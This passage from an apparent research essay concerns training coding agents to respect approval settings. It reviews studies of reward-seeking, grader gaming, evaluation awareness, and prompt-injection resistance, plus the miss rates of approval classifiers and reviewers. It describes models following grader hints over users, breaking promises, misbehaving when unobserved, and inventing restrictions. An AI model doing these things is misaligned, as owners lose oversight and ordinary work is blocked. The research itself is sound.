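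OpenAI already trains its models against false instructions, using an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's internal tests, the rate at which its models resisted malicious instructions hidden in third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, ran a harder test. When it allowed 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

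OpenAI also gave models a browsing task with no internet connection but a simulated message board, where posts urged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples, and Astra never did. These results suggest that agents can learn to resist false instructions, though a persistent attacker still succeeds in about one scenario in twelve. The tests cover malicious instructions in general, and false permission notices may be harder to resist if the agent has also learned to respond to real ones.

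### The reward-seeking objection

An agent trained in many settings might learn either to read the setting and follow it, or to work out what the grader will reward in each episode and do that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model has some representation of its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards.

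The concern that training could produce such a model is based on a selection argument. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that a pattern of reasoning becomes more common to the extent that it leads to behavior that gets the pattern selected, even if developers don't reward the pattern itself.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this on small language models. The reward depended on a hidden measure of quality, and the researchers tracked a trait that was correlated with quality but played no part in the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no output showed the trait, it couldn't change. The results matched the Price equation from population genetics, in which selection changes a trait's average in proportion to the trait's covariance with success:

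Δ*T* ∝ Cov(*R*, *T*)

Here *T* is the trait and *R* is the reward.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea to a larger training effort. It uses how common a behavior is at the start, and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives, to predict how reinforcement learning will change that behavior. Predicted and actual reward gains correlated at 0.79 across 318 runs. The method also predicted whether a reward function would amplify or suppress a misbehavior, such as unnecessary formatting.

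*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. This is the prediction most directly relevant to randomized settings, and it comes from a mathematical framework the paper introduces for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common.

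Suppose a developer divides 21,000 episodes equally among 21 settings. Training then has only 1,000 episodes in which to reinforce a habit that works in one setting, but all 21,000 in which to reinforce a strategy that works in every setting. With a single setting, it could reinforce either one in all 21,000. Randomization relies on this difference to favor general procedures over memorized ones, as Akkaya and colleagues suggested for the cube-turning hand. It can also favor working out what the grader checks, because that is a general procedure too.

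### What the argument assumes

*Physics of RL*, a separate toy model, gives one set of assumptions under which variety in environments leads to reward-seeking. It divides attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Each approach has its own success rate and learning speed, and practice in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. In simulations, reward-seeking became dominant once there were enough environments, and this took more environments when reward-seeking was rarer at the start.

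The result depends mainly on reasoning about reward raising the success rate on average, and on the skills that go with it transferring between environments at least as well as ordinary skills. The model also assumes that getting better at a task without reasoning about reward doesn't help an agent that does reason about it, which the post calls "probably pretty unrealistic". One commenter objected that the model ignores the effort of learning an extra skill, and noted that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, probably transfers well too.

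Reading the approval setting and following it works in all 21 settings, just as reward-seeking does. It should also be much more common than reward-seeking at the start of training, since language models already follow instructions. Varying the settings therefore favors both strategies over habits that work in only some of them, without favoring reward-seeking in particular.

The difference has to come from the rewards. If the grader ignores harm in unattended episodes, at *p* = 0.6 an agent that guesses this earns 1, while one that leaves the table alone earns 0.35. If 5% of episodes have a flaw of this size, guessing raises the average reward by about 0.03. This small advantage could add up over a long training run, especially if the agent learns to look for similar flaws everywhere.

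Training might also favor motives other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a wider family of motives and argues that reward-seeking has no special status within it. One alternative is to seek the return that training credits to each individual action.

### Evidence from o3 and Olmo

To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues had to change what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned it on synthetic articles, papers and textbooks written as if the intended belief were true. They didn't state the belief in the prompt because models may distrust claims made there.

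*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns that its grader rewards a certain coding style and then starts using it. The model might be trying to please the grader, or it might have concluded that users want that style too, so a single belief would not have been enough to tell which.

The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader rewards a feature *f* while another authority, such as the user, prefers its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The difference in behavior is the grader gap:

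grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader rewards *f* − rate of *f* when the grader rewards the opposite

A large positive gap means the model's behavior follows the grader rather than the other authority. In a check of the method, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its tasks had a grader gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

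They then measured the grader gap at several stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap tended to grow over the run. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the gap stayed small.

The late model's honesty also depended on its beliefs about grading. In one test, each model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Whether the late model kept its promise depended heavily on whether it thought the grader rewarded honesty or finishing at all costs. The early model's behavior changed much less. An agent faces a similar choice when it needs an approval and nobody is there to give it.

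The same conflict can appear within a single prompt. A late-stage model received a request for a random odd number, along with stray data suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4.

These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it believes its grader rewards. They don't show that variety causes this, because the experiment compared stages of one run rather than runs with different amounts of variety. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so the two results may be compatible.

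The motive behind o3's behavior is also uncertain. In a passage marked as personal opinion in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one researcher who had looked into o3's reasoning writes that the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is". The researcher says a common reaction is instead that the late-stage model was simply seeking reward in each episode.

Variety in training can also help. In 2025 experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that more diverse safety training was one of three measures that worked against this. The effect of variety probably depends on what the varied episodes reward.

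### Reasoning about grading in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI looks in Astra's written reasoning for a related behavior it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. If the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what a test is meant to measure, OpenAI calls this oversight gaming. Metagaming increased slightly over Astra's training, by an amount that varied between datasets.

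In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious misalignment flags than Sol, so awareness that appears in the reasoning doesn't explain Astra's improvement.

Apollo Research found much higher rates in its own tests of deception and sabotage, where Astra, at maximum reasoning effort, expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in those tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Astra may be aware of being evaluated even more often than this, because all these figures count only what the model writes down, and OpenAI found that Astra can control its written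 reasoning better than Sol can.

Randomized approval settings could make tests easier to recognize. If every training episode with an absent owner also contains a suspicious table, an agent may learn to treat the combination as a sign that it is being graded. It would then leave the table alone in tests because it expects a grade, a reason that might not apply in real use. Adding training episodes where the owner is absent and nothing is suspicious would make this clue less reliable.

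### Where respecting and guessing come apart

The best reply to the objection is that the two strategies produce the same behavior when the grader enforces the stated setting in every episode. Following the setting then earns the most reward, and an agent that guesses correctly does the same thing. In familiar settings, a user might never notice the difference.

However, that also means the training reward can't distinguish between them. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalizing a reward-seeking model for misbehavior may change only its beliefs about what earns reward. The underlying strategy could stay the same and lead to different behavior in several situations:

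- The grader has a flaw. An agent that respects the setting asks before deleting the table through an unguarded tool, while a reward-seeking agent deletes it if it believes nobody checks that tool.
- The rule is new. An owner might require approval before the agent sends any data outside the company. If training graders checked only deletions, a reward-seeking agent might treat the new rule as optional.
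- Something in the task hints at how the work will be scored. A reward-seeking agent may follow the hint instead of the owner's rule, as the o3 model did when it answered 4.
- Nobody is grading. In a real overnight run, a reward-seeking agent may conclude that a wrong deletion will have no consequences for it.

Unattended runs are the most worrying case because the owner isn't there to stop a mistake. If training penalizes misbehavior equally whether or not the owner is present, a reward-seeking agent learns that graders check unattended training episodes too. It may still misbehave once it believes it is no longer in training.

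A developer could test for this by measuring the grader gap in the pair of models proposed earlier, one trained in a fixed setting and the other in varied settings. The developer would fine-tune two copies of each model. One copy would learn that graders reward finishing the cleanup without a required approval, while owners want the agent to wait for it. The other copy would learn the reverse. If beliefs about the grader changed the deletion rate more in the model trained in varied settings, that would support the prediction of van der Weij and colleagues. If they changed it less, the varied training would have made the agent follow owners' rules more reliably.

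## Could other methods do the same job?

Randomized training is meant to teach the model itself the right behavior. A developer could instead leave approvals to the harness or a second model, rely on the agent to follow written instructions, or train a separate model for each setting and merge them.

### Leaving approvals to the harness

A rule enforced by the harness applies regardless of what the model has learned. Codex confines the agent's commands with the operating system's security features, and OpenAI notes that these limits also apply to any program the commands start. By default, the folder containing a project's version history stays read-only even when the agent can write to everything around it. Training can't offer the same guarantee, because it only makes a behavior more or less likely.

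But the harness can't make an agent raise a doubt that no rule anticipated. If a developer requires approval for every table deletion, the owner gets the same prompt for an empty `tmp_import` as for the table behind finance's yearly report, unless the agent explains its concern. When the owner is present, the agent earns only slightly less under this rule. At *p* = 0.02, it earns 0.88 by asking, compared with 0.9 by deleting immediately. In an unattended run, the harness blocks every deletion, so the agent leaves the table and earns 0.35.

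People also weaken rules that interrupt them, and the harness's guarantee lasts only while the user leaves the rule in place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Some users respond to such interruptions by switching to full access or by allowing every command that begins with `python`. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

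### Sending approvals to a second model

Auto-review in Codex passes approval requests to a separate agent, which sees the user's messages, the tool calls and their outputs. In the snapshot, it approved 713 of the 720 requests. After four of the seven denials the main agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that auto-review stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often than manual mode. That figure measures convenience; on safety, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task.

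Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that hiding the agent's prose prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. The classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent.

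A human reviewer may do worse than the classifier. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so the owner of a real database would probably catch more.

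The two reviewers would handle the suspicious table differently. Claude Code sends calls to outside tools through its classifier, but the classifier doesn't receive the query history that the agent read, so it can judge only whether a request to tidy the database authorizes deleting a table. Codex's reviewer could read that history, but it would review the deletion only if the tool call needs approval.

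Adding a reviewer changes who answers approval requests, and that is itself a setting an agent could encounter in training. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Unlike an absent owner, the reviewer can reply at any hour. It gives a reason for each denial, and Codex tells the agent not to use a workaround to reach the same outcome. After three denials in a row, Codex interrupts the agent, while Claude Code returns to manual approval or, if nobody is there to ask, ends the process.

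If developers add a model reviewer alongside owners who reply promptly, reply late or are absent, the number of distinct Codex settings rises from 21 to 27. The agent may not always know which setting applies. Michael and Roesner (2026) found in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" option sometimes used a model reviewer without telling the user.

An agent trained only with a reviewer present could learn to attempt every deletion and rely on the reviewer to block the wrong ones. Suppose, borrowing Anthropic's error rates, that a reviewer blocks 83% of wrong deletions and 0.4% of harmless ones, and that the agent reports any table it couldn't delete. At *p* = 0.3 in an unattended run, attempting every deletion then earns 0.58 on average, compared with 0.35 for leaving the table alone. The agent might keep attempting every deletion after the user switched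 the reviewer off. Penalizing blocked attempts or including training episodes without a reviewer would counter this.

### Relying on written instructions

A developer could state the approval policy in the prompt and trust the model to follow it. This takes almost no work, and it works very well when the rule is explicit. In *DelegationBench*, three models had to decide whether to act or ask under a written policy. Each model's accuracy, averaged equally between cases where it should act and cases where it should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions.

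Performance is much less reliable when the user's instructions leave room for interpretation. Ten models judged whether a proposed action needed the user's permission, and were then given the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model asked for permission less often than it had judged permission necessary. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite judged it necessary in 47.5% of cases but asked in only 4.2% of tasks. The tasks never mentioned permission, which may explain part of the drop. How often a model chose to act also varied between equivalent ways of posing the question, by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B.

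A vague policy can also lead an agent to invent rules. Long-running agents replace their history with a summary, and Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, checked such summaries for permissions and restrictions that didn't exist. Replacing the line "Some actions need approval." with one that specified where requirements come from cut invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks. Requests for necessary approvals barely changed. The models had only 8 to 20 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to current products. Still, rewriting one sentence takes far less work than a training run, so it is worth trying first.

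Summaries can lose real rules too. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. None did while the rule was visible. After a summary replaced the history, they broke it in 30% of cases. In a smaller test with three models, violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message and not at all when it was in the system message, which the harness preserved. Reinserting the rule after each summary brought violations back to zero.

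Randomized training can't replace this safeguard, because an agent can't adapt to a policy that is no longer in its prompt. At most, the training could teach the agent to look up the policy when it doesn't see one.

Relying on instructions doesn't always avoid special training, since OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to follow written confirmation policies.

### Training specialists and merging them

Another option is to train a separate agent for each setting and then combine them. Developers already do this for different skills. KwaiKAT trained five specialists, in software engineering, general tool use, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge, and merged them into KAT-Coder-V2.5 by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A single student model attempts each task, and a label on the task selects the specialist that acts as its teacher. The teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose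 each possible next token at every point in the student's attempt. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's by minimizing

Σ*ₜ* *wₜ* KL( π(· | *Hₜ*) ‖ π*_d*(· | *Hₜ*) )

Here π is the student, π*_d* is the teacher for domain *d*, and *Hₜ* is everything in the attempt so far. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student and teacher assign the same token probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The weight *wₜ* falls when the student and teacher favor different tokens, because the teacher's predictions are unreliable in situations its own actions would never have led to. For the same reason, KwaiKAT first trains the student to imitate transcripts written by the teachers, and it ignores the rest of an attempt once the student and teacher have diverged for too long.

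Applying this method to approval settings, with the setting *s* replacing the domain *d*, is an inference. The nearest precedent is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning with different length penalties for three levels of reasoning effort, followed by distillation from more than ten teachers. The response format indicates which level to use, and the highest level also adds an instruction to the prompt. As with approval settings, the correct behavior on the same task can differ between these modes.

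The method would help with the problem described earlier, that an agent learns nothing about asking if it never asks. A specialist trained only with an owner present would still have to discover that asking is rewarded, but stalled unattended runs would no longer discourage it from asking. The student could then learn from attempts in which it deletes the table, because the teacher would assign that deletion a low probability.

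However, the student inherits the teachers' mistakes. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists without any task rewards. If the specialist for attended runs never learned to ask, nothing in such a merge would correct the student.

A more serious problem arises when the prompt doesn't reveal whether the owner is present. At *p* = 0.1, the attended specialist asks 99% of the time and the unattended one asks 1% of the time. A student that weights both teachers equally matches them best by asking at random half the time. If an unanswered question reduces the reward by 0.05, the student gets about 0.56, compared with 0.625 for always asking first and treating silence as absence. Neither specialist can teach the student to find out whether anyone is there, because neither needed to do so. The developer would need to train another specialist with owners who are sometimes present, which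 is randomization on a smaller scale.

Merging can also lose much of what the specialists learned. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, merged six specialists that had drifted far from their shared starting model:

| Model | Average score | Share of the specialists' gain kept |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Shared starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
| Plain multi-teacher distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
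| Best method of combining weights directly | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Strongest earlier distillation method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| Each specialist in its own domain | 73.67 | 100% |

The method starts the student from an average of all the models' weights and trains it mainly on questions that a specialist gets right and the original model gets wrong. The percentages look dramatic partly because the specialists had gained only 3.57 points. Approval specialists would probably drift less because they would share most of their skills, but they would disagree on nearly identical prompts, which merging a mathematics specialist with a coding specialist doesn't test.

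Evidence on whether specialists beat mixed training is divided. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives the usual argument for specialists, that joint reinforcement learning has to reconcile updates that may compete, and *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) says good results across several domains are hard to achieve with joint training. But in a four-task comparison in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), plain multi-teacher distillation quickly approached the specialists' average score and then leveled off. Mixed reinforcement learning improved more slowly but finished about 3 points above the specialists' average.

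### How often each setting should appear

A developer who randomizes has to choose how often to draw each setting. Drawing them in proportion to real use makes the average training reward match the average result for users, provided the rewards reflect real losses. But it gives the agent little practice with settings that are rare but dangerous. In 21,000 episodes, a setting that makes up 0.1% of real use would appear about 21 times, compared with 1,000 times if all 21 settings were drawn equally often. If one task in 20 contains a suspicious table, the agent would see about one such table in that setting instead of 50.

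The tasks need as much attention as the settings. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous situations to test their reviewer, so they added synthetic ones. Usage also changes quickly. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, so proportions measured in June would already have been out of date.

When the prompt states the setting, each setting's share of training episodes doesn't change which behavior is best in that setting. It affects only how quickly and reliably the agent learns that behavior, so it helps to draw rare settings more often. A developer can aim for the highest average reward in real use by weighting each episode by *D*(*s*)/*u*(*s*), where *D*(*s*) is the setting's share of real use and *u*(*s*) is its share of training. But the weighting reduces the influence of rare settings again,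 so a developer who is especially worried about them should leave it out.

When the setting is hidden, the proportions do change the best behavior, because the agent learns to expect them. Suppose equal numbers of owners in training answer promptly, late or never, so two-thirds answer, but only a tenth do in real use. At *p* = 0.1, the agent learns to ask first. If an unanswered question carries a penalty of 0.05, this mistake loses only 0.015 per table. If an unanswered question stalls the run, the agent gets 0.08 instead of 0.5. Real proportions are therefore most useful when the agent has to guess availability, and an even spread is better for rules stated in the prompt.

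### Combining the methods

Randomized training, a reviewing model and harness limits work together because they act at different points. Training changes what the agent attempts, the reviewer stops some bad requests, and the harness enforces limits on the rest. If a trained agent attempted 10% of possible wrong deletions and a reviewer missed 17% of those attempts, 1.7% would get past the reviewer, assuming the two models' errors were independent. The real figure would probably be higher, since the same ambiguous remark from a user could mislead both models. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

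Written instructions are part of randomized training, because the agent has to read the setting somewhere. Training a specialist agent for each setting is closer to a substitute, at least when the prompt always identifies the setting.

Randomization is unnecessary for an agent that only ever runs in one setting, because the developer can train it for that setting directly. It also adds little when the developer can list every action that needs approval and have the harness check each one, as with payments above a fixed amount. It is also unnecessary if an existing model passes the switching test with a precise policy in its system message, so developers should run that test before doing any new training. A model is most likely to fail when it has to recognize for itself that an action is risky, no harness rule covers the tool, and it can't tell whether anyone will answer.
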